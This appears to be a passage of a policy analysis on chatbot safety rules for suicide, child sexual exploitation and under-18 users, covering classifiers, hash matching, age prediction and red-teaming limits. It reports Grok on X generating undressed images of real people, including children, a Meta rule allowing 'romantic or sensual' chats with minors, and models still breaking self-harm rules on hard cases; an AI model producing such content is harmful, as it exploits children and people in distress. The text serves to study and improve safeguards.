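> 3. If the user expresses any other wish to be dead or to hurt themselves, respond to what they said and give a helpline once. Repeat the helpline if the danger grows or they ask for it. If the thoughts are long-standing, ask whether today is different.
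> 4. If the user is worried about someone else, help them ask that person directly and find support. Then ask how the user is doing.
> 5. If an ordinary request might be preparation for death, such as giving away a pet, help with it and ask one open question about the reason. If other messages suggest despair, follow rule 3 instead.

Ana and Ben should now give much the same answers to the first five messages. They may still disagree about whether the dog's owner is moving abroad or preparing for suicide. But the rule gives them the same reply, which is to help find a home for the dog and ask what is happening on Friday. In its October 2025 rule on illicit requests, OpenAI told the model never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to comply. The question about Friday is different because the user gets help with the dog whatever they answer.

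The classifier can use the same clauses as labels and attach more than one to a message. A reviewer can turn them into specific questions, such as whether the reply described a method or asked the reason for the request. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study agreed fairly well when they had questions like these.

Six messages are too few to find every gap. OpenAI's example of a user who has lost a job and wants to buy an everyday item shows another one. The user hasn't expressed a wish to die, and buying something isn't much like giving away a pet, so Ana might name a shop while Ben follows clause 3. If clause 5 covered all purchases, the chatbot would question people about ordinary shopping. The better fix is to add this message to the rule as a borderline example, with a reply that responds to the despair and doesn't name any shops. Beside it would be the same question from someone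 who shows no sign of distress, with a reply that simply answers it.

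## Rules against the sexual exploitation of children

A rule on sexual content about children can be blunter than a rule on suicide. But it is hard to word it so that chatbots don't turn away victims, and hard to enforce it against people who look for loopholes.

### What the rules forbid and what they must allow

OpenAI forbids customers from using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. Its list of banned uses includes CSAM, grooming and sexual role-play involving minors. Businesses that build tools for children on OpenAI's models may not allow even suggestive material. The general ban on exploitation covers sexual extortion, or sextortion, which means threatening to spread someone's sexual images unless they pay or send more. A request to write such a threat may contain no sexual words, so a good rule describes the banned conduct as well as the banned content.

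Victims of sextortion may also write to a chatbot. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation through its CyberTipline. These include an average of 137 reports a day of sextortion for money, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Many cases involve teenage boys, and NCMEC knows of at least three dozen in the United States who died by suicide after offenders targeted them. A boy who tells a chatbot that he is being sextorted may therefore also need the chatbot to respond to suicide risk. The chatbot should also tell him that he can get help with the images from services such as NCMEC's free Take It Down, which gives participating platforms a code they can use to find and remove copies.

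A chatbot that refused to discuss the topic at all would fail this boy and others with good reasons to raise it. A teacher may want a lesson on the warning signs of grooming, and a survivor may want help with a statement to the police. Therapists and lawyers deal with abuse in their work. Some adults who are attracted to children seek help to avoid offending, and refusing to help them doesn't protect anyone.

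In most of these cases, the developer can base the rule on what the reply would let someone do. The chatbot can describe signs that help a parent recognise grooming, but it shouldn't provide a plan for winning a child's trust. It can help a survivor put an account in order without adding sexual detail. The lawyer's case is harder because OpenAI's February 2025 ban on summarising sexual content involving minors could cover a court's factual description of abuse. Limiting the ban to content that sexualises the child, and giving a legal summary as an example of what is allowed, would solve most of this problem.

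Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes no exception for fiction. It closes the accounts of users who try to get its model to write stories that put minors in "sexually inappropriate and/or abusive situations". It also reports these users to NCMEC when apparent CSAM is involved, for instance when someone uploads it as part of a role-play.

Read literally, OpenAI's phrase covers more than Anthropic's ban on sexualising minors, because a novel about a neglected child also puts a minor in an abusive situation. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend to cover such novels. A workable rule would let a novelist establish that abuse happened and follow its effects, but would never allow the abuse to be described in a sexual way. It should also apply when a user calls a character an adult but every other detail describes a child.

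### A shared framework

The closest thing to an industry standard is Safety by Design, a set of principles launched in April 2024 by the group All Tech Is Human and Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. Thorn (2025) lists 11 companies that have adopted them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but not xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The principles cover a model's development, release and later maintenance. For development, according to OpenAI's *Adopting safety by design principles* (2024), companies commit to removing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from training data, reporting any they confirm and repeatedly stress-testing their models.

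The commitments are voluntary, and Meta (2024) adopted them "to be applied as appropriate". Signatories also agreed to disclose their progress. According to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, Thorn recommended reporting every three months, but only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed, and the rest report once a year. For Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025), some companies pointed to existing transparency documents, which makes the disclosures hard to compare.

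Signing the principles evidently didn't guarantee reports that the police could use. Two signatories, Amazon (for its AI services) and Invoke, are on NCMEC's list of 12 companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked the information needed to work out where the offence took place. The list also includes xAI and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI's companion chatbots. NCMEC says Amazon's and xAI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

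Thorn has since written another protocol with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Thorn sees such technical standards as a way to let third parties audit companies, which the progress reports do not do.

### The safeguards in order

OpenAI has described its safeguards, from training to police involvement. It begins by removing CSAM and other exploitative material from the training data, so that the model doesn't learn to produce it. Screening can find a large amount of such material, as in 2025, when Amazon's AI services sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports of possible CSAM in training data. Even after this material is removed, a model may still be able to produce CSAM by combining what it learned from innocent pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography.

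OpenAI then trains the model to refuse, whether the request is for text, images, audio or video. Some users try to get around the refusals, so the company also checks what people upload and ask for.

One check is hash matching, in which software turns a file into a hash, a short code that identifies it, and compares it with the hashes of known CSAM. This lets a developer recognise an illegal image without keeping a copy. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to their shared list, and by the end of 2025 they had given more than 12.1 million hashes to 78 companies. OpenAI uses hashes from Thorn's library and from its own child safety team. Hash matching is useful because offenders share the same files for years. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC. The method cannot detect newly made images, because their hashes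 are not on any list.

To detect new child sexual abuse material (CSAM), OpenAI runs a Thorn classifier on uploads and uses other classifiers to assess prompts in context. OpenAI has seen users upload CSAM and ask ChatGPT to describe it in detail, and the upload checks are meant to catch the file before the model answers. Human experts review only cases that a classifier has flagged, so they don't see what the classifiers miss.

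OpenAI immediately bans the account of anyone it finds uploading or requesting child sexual abuse material, and an investigations team looks for people who return with new accounts. If the person is using another company's app, OpenAI tells that company, which can ban the user. OpenAI ends access for companies that let the problem persist. To make offenders easier to trace, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* asks developers to link every upload to a user and recommends sending OpenAI an identifier for that user.

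This process ends with a report to NCMEC. Federal law requires US companies to report suspected CSAM, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking once they become aware of them. NCMEC makes the reports available to police, often abroad, because 77 per cent of the 2025 reports concerned users outside the United States. When OpenAI has evidence that someone is still abusing a child, it investigates further and sends a supplementary report.

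### What the figures count

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. NCMEC at first said that 1.5 million of them were linked to generative AI, compared with 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. But almost three-quarters of these were reports from Amazon about training data, and they contained no usable information about an offender or victim. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* no longer mentions Amazon and gives the number of AI-linked reports as "more than 400,000". With that figure, AI-linked reports rose about sixfold in a year instead of about 22-fold.

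The smaller total still combines different kinds of reports. In more than 200,000 of them, NCMEC couldn't tell how anyone had used AI. In another 145,000, people had used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, but the reports included no text prompts that might have shown what they wanted. About 30,000 concerned attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a prompt, and about 7,000 concerned people who had generated or possessed it. Companies also often fail to label AI-generated files. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 such images and videos between 2023 and 2025, while the companies labelled just over 11,000.

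The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, counts images and videos that its analysts have assessed. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives 8,029 realistic AI-generated items for 2025, a rise of 14 per cent. Videos account for all of that rise, having increased from 13 to 3,440 in a year, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). If the IWF counted both years the same way, still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

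Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. The increase is steep, but it follows a year in which the number of still images apparently fell by about a third. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, reports that 65 per cent of AI videos in 2025 were in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43 per cent of other videos.

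OpenAI's figures show why report counts don't measure how common the abuse is. The company sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). But the pieces of content covered by those reports rose only about 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559.

Neither figure is a count of offenders, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or file and also counts supplementary reports. The total also depends on how many people use ChatGPT, what they can upload and how hard the company looks for violations. To estimate prevalence, a developer would have to check a random sample of uploads and conversations, publish the share that broke the rules and allow for violations its reviewers missed.

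### Testing without producing the material

Before releasing a model, developers usually look for weaknesses by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. For most kinds of harm, a tester can ask for the forbidden output and see what the model produces. But a tester who asks an image model for CSAM may commit a crime if the safeguards fail and the model generates it.

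OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that US law makes it illegal to red team models with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), "even simulated". The federal definition of child pornography covers pictures and video, including computer-generated images indistinguishable from a real child. Tests that produce only text therefore carry less legal risk, though obscenity law can apply to writing. OpenAI wants lawmakers to make testing easier, and it has supported a New York bill to protect companies that responsibly detect and report CSAM.

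The UK has created a new offence and a way to permit tests. The section of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 headed *Child sexual abuse image-generators* makes it a crime to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, as a minister told the House of Lords in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The offence had not come into force by August 2026.

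The same Act contains a "technology testing defence", which lets a minister permit organisations to possess these tools for purposes such as finding out what they can do, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The government planned for "authorised testers", including technology companies and child safety charities, to examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The defence protects nobody until ministers make regulations and authorise someone. It also can't protect a company that runs the same test in the United States.

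Developers without such permission have to test indirectly. They can send a model written requests, with image generation switched off, and check that it refuses. They can test whether an image model produces sexual images of adults, since a model that can't is less likely to produce sexual images of children. An organisation that may lawfully hold CSAM can run a developer's classifier on it and return only the scores. Meta says it conducts extensive red teaming on child exploitation with experts, and Anthropic includes child safety specialists in its policy tests. But a developer can pass all of these indirect tests and still not know whether a determined user could get an illegal image from the finished product.

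### Grok in early 2026

Grok has an account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter photographs of real people. In late 2025 and early 2026, many used it to make images that showed people undressed, including children. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later, citing reports of images that "may amount to" CSAM or intimate image abuse. By 15 January, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

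Ofcom has not published an estimate of the number of images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of CSAM images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Ofcom has not concluded that all of these images are legally CSAM.

Hash matching could do little to prevent this. An ordinary photograph of a child isn't on a list of known CSAM, and it contains no abuse for an upload classifier to detect. The image Grok produced was new, so it wasn't on a list either. The safeguards that could have worked were a check on the request, a refusal by the model, or a check on the image before Grok posted it.

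Vergnolle also criticizes X's planning. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

Ofcom explained in February 2026 that the UK's Online Safety Act didn't regulate chatbots that let people interact only with the chatbot itself, didn't search the web and couldn't generate pornography. Ofcom could investigate X, because users share images there, but it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by xAI's standalone Grok service.

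Later that month Ofcom announced that its researchers would examine Grok on X directly, using Ofcom-managed accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. By mid-October it had made no findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the investigation now focuses on illegal content, after X fixed a weakness in its age checks for pornography. That weakness was not directly related to the Grok reports. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not announced a decision by early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

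## Rules for users under 18, and deciding who they are

A developer with special rules for teenagers has to justify treating them differently from adults, write down the differences, and work out which users are teenagers.

### What developmental research supports

OpenAI bases its restrictions for teenagers partly on research into child development. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four ways teenagers differ from adults: how they perceive risk, control impulses, respond to peers and regulate emotions.

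The American Psychological Association (APA) applied this kind of research to AI in a health advisory of June 2025. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes its warning that adolescents may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding. The APA therefore expects them to trust AI characters too readily, particularly those that present themselves as friends or mentors. It asks developers to prioritize protecting young users from manipulation, exploitation and damage to their offline relationships, according to the UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel in report calling for guardrails, education* (2025). The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* describes a later APA advisory on general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps used without clinical oversight.

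Several rules follow fairly directly from research on how teenagers differ from adults. If teenagers are quick to trust a chatbot that behaves like a friend, it shouldn't pretend to be one. If they find it harder to stop, it should interrupt long sessions. It should also refuse to help with dangerous viral challenges, because teenagers have weaker impulse control and face stronger peer pressure. But the research doesn't show that any of these rules protects them.

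It also gives no clear reason to draw the line at 18. The American Psychological Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being* generally treats adolescence as ages 10 to 25, and the APA's chief executive has asked developers to be more protective of younger users. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, found that teenagers of 13 or 14 were significantly more likely than older ones to trust a chatbot's advice, according to KPUG 1170's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Yet its testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, found no meaningful difference in language or content between ChatGPT accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, as *ChatGPT for Teens* reports. One set of rules for everyone under 18 is easier to enforce, but it will probably be too strict for some 17-year-olds or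 too loose for some 13-year-olds.

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

In November 2025 OpenAI published its Teen Safety Blueprint, a plan for the industry and lawmakers as well as its own staff. Under the plan, companies would identify teenagers, write separate rules for them, apply those rules when a user's age is in doubt, and provide parental controls.

The Under-18 Principles followed in December and apply to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments: put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline support, treat teenagers as teenagers, and set clear expectations. The first probably makes the most practical difference, because it means the model should prioritize a teenager's safety over their freedom to explore a subject when the two conflict.

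If a conversation turns to self-harm, teenagers should get stronger guardrails than adults and be encouraged to find trusted support offline. As with adults, the model should urge them to get immediate help if they are in imminent danger. OpenAI also reduces teenagers' exposure to depictions of self-harm and to content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming. Under the December rules, models were to avoid immersive romantic role-play with teenagers, according to CDO Magazine.

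The rule on secrecy is harder to write. OpenAI tells the model not to help a minor hide symptoms or communications from a trusted caregiver. The word "trusted" is essential, because a girl whose father hits her has good reason to hide her messages from him. The chatbot should help her find another adult. The December principles also limit the concern to secrets about unsafe behaviour. A boy who hasn't told his parents that he is gay isn't hiding unsafe behaviour, and a chatbot that pressed him to tell them could put him at risk.

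In August 2026 OpenAI gathered these rules and some new ones into ChatGPT for Teens, a set of prompts, classifiers, settings and interface features, rather than a separate app or model, for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Under the updated Model Spec, it also should not call itself a teenager's friend unprompted. The Spec also forbids first-person sexual or violent role-play, "even if it is non-graphic and non-explicit". A teenager therefore can't act out a sword fight with ChatGPT, but can presumably still ask for a story about one.

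Other features address when and how long teenagers use ChatGPT, rather than content. ChatGPT suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Teenagers and parents can set "Quiet Hours" when the service is unavailable. Parents with linked accounts may also receive alerts about some kinds of danger.

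The ban on implied feelings can conflict with the rules on suicide. The Youth AI Safety Institute objected to phrases such as "that sounds upsetting" and "I'm glad you told me", because they suggest mental states. But OpenAI wants the chatbot to acknowledge the feelings of someone in distress. "That sounds upsetting" describes the user's situation, so it seems fine. "I'm glad you told me" claims that the chatbot has a feeling, and "It's good that you told someone" would be just as kind. The need to acknowledge distress does not justify ChatGPT telling a tester that its favourite colour was "Probably deep blue". A few paired examples like these would help a reviewer more than the general ban does.

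### A rule that Meta's staff had approved

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

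Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Politicians from both major US parties condemned the rule.

A contractor who marked a romantic reply to a 13-year-old as acceptable would have been applying this rule correctly. A test of the model's compliance would also have passed the reply, because it would have used the same rule. The document stated that it described acceptable replies, not necessarily ideal or even preferable ones. That caveat may partly explain why reviewers approved the passage, but a model trained on merely acceptable replies can learn to produce them. Several departments approved the text, but it evidently also needed review by people who work with children.

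Meta replaced the rule in stages. At the end of August it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance with teenagers, and to direct them to expert resources instead. It also limited which AI characters teenagers could use. Business Insider then obtained revised guidelines for contractors, which banned romantic role-play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. In October Meta said the standard for PG-13 films would guide its AI's replies to teenagers. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready, but let them keep using its general assistant.

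The new limits on romantic conversations were needed. The interim rule on suicide is more doubtful, because a chatbot that will only refer a frightened teenager to resources can't ask what is happening.

### Whether to admit minors at all

Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be at least 18. In December 2025 it said that classifiers flag conversations in which users say they are under 18, and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. But it lets other businesses build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards.

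Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It still let them use the service for other activities, such as making videos and stories. Google has been more permissive. It opened Gemini to teenagers, with stricter content rules than for adults, and in 2025 began allowing children under 13 to use it if their parents manage their accounts.

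The rules differ partly because the products do. Much of Character.AI's appeal is the relationship a user has with a character, so a strict rule against emotional dependence would have left little of the original product. ChatGPT can follow such a rule and still help with tasks such as algebra.

The main argument for letting teenagers use chatbots is that chatbots are useful to them. OpenAI compares keeping teenagers off AI to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. It says nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. In an independent survey, Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 57 per cent of US teenagers said they had used chatbots to search for information and 54 per cent for help with schoolwork, while 12 per cent had received emotional support. A chatbot can be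 particularly useful to students who have nobody at home to help them.

Supporters of exclusion reply that a product can be useful and still unsafe. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognise and respond properly to mental health conditions that affect young people. Its founder had already said that no teenager should use Meta AI until Meta fixed its safety failures. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) calls for OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the teen version.

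On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky of Common Sense Media wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that a separate version for teenagers was the right direction in principle. Seven weeks later, after testing it, the organisation asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them something safe. One reason, Torney told Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, was that the new version behaved much like the old one and parents would have no way of knowing. Parents who trust a protection that doesn't work may watch their children less closely than they would if they had been promised none.

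Exclusion is hard to enforce. Scientific American reports Pew data in which 59 per cent of US teenagers said they used ChatGPT. If OpenAI banned them all, those who were honest about their age would leave, and others would register as adults and get none of the protections for teenagers. Exclusion would at least end the marketing to teenagers and give parents a clear rule. It makes most sense for companion products, because teenagers lose less if they are banned from those. For a general-purpose chatbot, a restricted version looks like the better choice, but only if the restrictions work.

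### Three ways to establish age

All these policies depend on knowing who is under 18. The simplest method is self-declaration, where users enter their date of birth. This costs almost nothing and collects little data, but a child can enter a false date.

Age prediction checks for signs that a user's stated age is wrong. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company may consider the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long it has existed. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it gives them the teen version. The prediction can change, so an adult may be moved into the teen version after months of ordinary use.

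The third method is to check a selfie or government ID. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, an ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting their age.

OpenAI combines all three methods, but the combination is much better at correcting the error when an adult is mistaken for a teen than when a teen is mistaken for an adult. When the system moves an adult into the teen version, it emails them and they can prove their age, but a 14-year-old who passes as an adult has no reason to report the mistake.

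An invented example shows how both kinds of error add up. Suppose a service has 1 million users, of whom 10 per cent are minors. Its age prediction has 90 per cent recall, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults. Then:

- it finds 100,000 × 0.90 = 90,000 minors and misses 10,000;
- it misplaces 900,000 × 0.05 = 45,000 adults;
- adults make up 45,000 ÷ (90,000 + 45,000), or one third, of the people in the teen version.

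The developer could make the system more cautious. If recall rose to 95 per cent and the share of adults flagged rose to 10 per cent, the system would miss only 5,000 minors but put 90,000 adults in the teen version, where they would make up nearly half of the users. For each additional minor it found, the system would misplace nine more adults.

Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what happens to the adults mistaken for minors. In ChatGPT they lose some content until they verify their age. Under a policy that excludes minors, they could lose their account. Such mistakes could affect many people. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that Meta blocked more than 750,000 under-16 accounts in Australia. If 2 per cent of those decisions were wrong, about 15,000 people lost access by mistake.

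### Known errors

OpenAI concedes on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect", but gives no error rates there. The best-known figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system had at times classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. The Decoder also cites the newspaper's estimate of about 100 million under-age users a week. If the error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would be treated as adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same 12 per cent but also takes it from the Journal, so the figure still rests on a single report.

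Neither account gives the number of adults the system wrongly treated as minors. Without that number, the 12 per cent figure is hard to judge, because a system could avoid missing any minors by treating everyone as a child. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who worried that proving their age would invade their privacy.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether ChatGPT would detect minors using accounts registered to adults. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and, over seven days, sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents. Some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, once giving the age correctly, but the accounts never moved to the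 teen version.

A week-long test on a few new accounts can't establish an error rate, and OpenAI's system may need more history than that. But the chatbot shouldn't need weeks of data to respond to a user who says they are 13. People joke, write fiction or let a child borrow their phone, so one remark may not justify changing an account permanently. The chatbot could apply the rules for teenagers for the rest of the conversation and ask the user to confirm their age later. This would be only a small inconvenience to an adult who was joking.

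Torney and Radesky also ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in. Most of the signals OpenAI describes come from an account's history, which a logged-out visitor doesn't have. Common Sense Media (2026) criticised xAI's Grok for not adequately identifying users under 18.

### Privacy

An age prediction system has to examine adults too in order to find the minors. OpenAI says in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. The system uses information a chatbot service already holds, but someone who agreed to have a conversation stored didn't necessarily agree to have it used to guess their age. Where the option is available, users can stop the predictions by verifying their age with Persona, but they have to provide a selfie or a document.

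Documents carry a different risk, because users can't change a leaked passport photo the way they would a password. OpenAI says that Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. These limits reduce the damage a leak could do, but users have to trust both companies to follow them.

Anonymity matters particularly to people in crisis. An adult who wants to talk about suicidal thoughts may not be willing to show identification first. OpenAI usually lets people its system has moved into the teen version keep using it without verifying their age. This is a reasonable compromise, provided the teen version supports people in crisis well. It would be much worse if people who refused to verify lost access altogether.

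OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* asks lawmakers to require "privacy-preserving age assurance" and proportionate safeguards. One test of proportionality would be whether stronger proof of age is required only where a mistake about age would do more harm. For example, a selfie check is easier to justify before erotic role-play than before help with a spreadsheet.

### What OpenAI reports about teenage use

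OpenAI published its first figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, the same day as the Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment. Teenagers use it for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

These figures suggest that most teenagers use ChatGPT moderately, but a low average can conceal very heavy use. Suppose 98 per cent of teenagers spend 10 minutes a day on it and 2 per cent spend four hours. The average is

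0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 240 = 14.6 minutes,

and the 2 per cent account for about a third of all the time. If ChatGPT has about 100 million users under 18, 2 per cent of them is 2 million people. Those are the users for whom OpenAI wrote its rule on emotional dependence, so a breakdown of what they talk about would be more useful than the average.

OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of these teenagers would have stopped anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would have to compare these conversations with equally long ones in which it withheld the reminder at random.

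Reminders may also be rare. Across nearly 2,000 prompts, the Institute's testers saw two, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split between several chats. This suggests the system timed each chat separately, although OpenAI had described the limit as 90 minutes of use within three hours. A teenager who starts a new chat for each subject might never see a reminder.

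Users with access to the teen version sent more messages about education, which OpenAI presents as progress. The version offers study prompts and steers homework requests towards its tutoring mode, so one would expect more of these messages whether or not anyone learned more. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* also announces a council of teenagers to advise the company, who could tell it things that message counts don't show. The usage figures presumably cover only accounts that OpenAI has identified as belonging to teenagers, so they would omit a 14-year-old who registered as an adult to avoid the restrictions.

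## Building the rules into the model and its filters

A written rule has no effect until a developer turns it into training data, instructions and software. Under one clause of the revised rule on suicide, if a user expresses a wish to be dead, the chatbot should respond to what they said and give a helpline once. When a user writes, "I keep wishing I wouldn't wake up," at least five parts of the system can affect what happens next.

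### One rule in five places

The first is post-training. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI had clinicians write ideal replies to mental health messages and rate the replies of different models. A developer can train a model to imitate the ideal replies, then grade the model's own replies against the taxonomy and reinforce those that score well. The model should then handle wordings that nobody wrote an example for, and the behaviour carries over to every app that uses the model.

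Training changes what a model tends to do but does not guarantee that it will follow the rules. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model before and after the update, on cases OpenAI had chosen because its models handled them badly. The share of replies without disallowed content rose from 80.5 to 89.0 per cent in the category for self-harm instructions, and from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent in the category for self-harm intent. Failures fell by a little under half in both categories, but the updated model still broke the rules in about one in nine of the hard cases on instructions.

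The system prompt is much quicker to change. In June 2026, Anthropic found that two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It dealt with this largely by updating the Claude.ai system prompt. With Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found that the prompt's safety instructions improved the handling of harmful requests. People who use Claude through other companies' apps don't get these instructions.

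A classifier can catch what training and the prompt miss. Anthropic's classifier scans active conversations on Claude.ai and triggers the helpline banner. OpenAI also uses classifiers to block replies that break its rules, with stronger protections for minors and people who haven't logged in. But OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that some replies that should have been blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was. For example, a classifier could mistake "I keep wishing I wouldn't wake up" for a complaint about being tired.

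Rerouting sends the message to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes the original plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers. OpenAI trains these models with "deliberative alignment", a method that teaches them the safety policies directly and trains them to reason about how the policies apply. In OpenAI's tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently than other models. Many adults objected to the switch. A technical weakness is that ChatGPT chooses the model message by message, so someone who mentions suicide and then changes the subject may go straight back to the original model.

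Response steering keeps the same model but changes its instructions. When a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic can automatically add text to Claude's system prompt. Anthropic's published example is a user who seems to be making spam or malware, but an added line such as "this user may be suicidal, so ask about it and give a helpline" would work the same way. Steering interrupts the user less than blocking a reply, but it works only if the model follows the new instruction.

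These layers protect users less than you might expect from their number, because an indirect message that the model mishandles may well get past the classifier too. Suppose the model mishandles 10 per cent of difficult messages and the classifier misses 10 per cent. Both would fail on 1 per cent of the messages if their errors were unrelated, but on 10 per cent if they failed on exactly the same ones. Rerouting and steering can't help with the messages that both miss, because neither starts until something has detected the risk.

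### How many false alarms to accept

A developer can measure a classifier by counting three things: relevant messages it flags (true positives), irrelevant messages it flags (false positives) and relevant messages it misses (false negatives). Then

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).

The false-positive rate is the share of all irrelevant messages that the classifier flags.

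Take 1 million messages, of which 0.05 per cent are relevant, as in OpenAI's estimate for suicidal thinking. That makes 500 relevant messages and 999,500 others. A classifier with 90 per cent recall finds 450 of the 500. Its precision depends on the false-positive rate:

- at 1 per cent, it also flags 9,995 irrelevant messages, so precision is 450 ÷ 10,445, or about 4 per cent;
- at 0.1 per cent, it flags about 1,000 irrelevant messages, so precision is 450 ÷ 1,450, or about 31 per cent.

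Even the second classifier is wrong about two of every three messages it flags.

Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). F1 depends heavily on how common the relevant messages are. The classifier with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would score 0.94 on a test set where half the messages were relevant, but 0.08 on the million messages above. A classifier with a high F1 on a benchmark can therefore still raise many false alarms in use.

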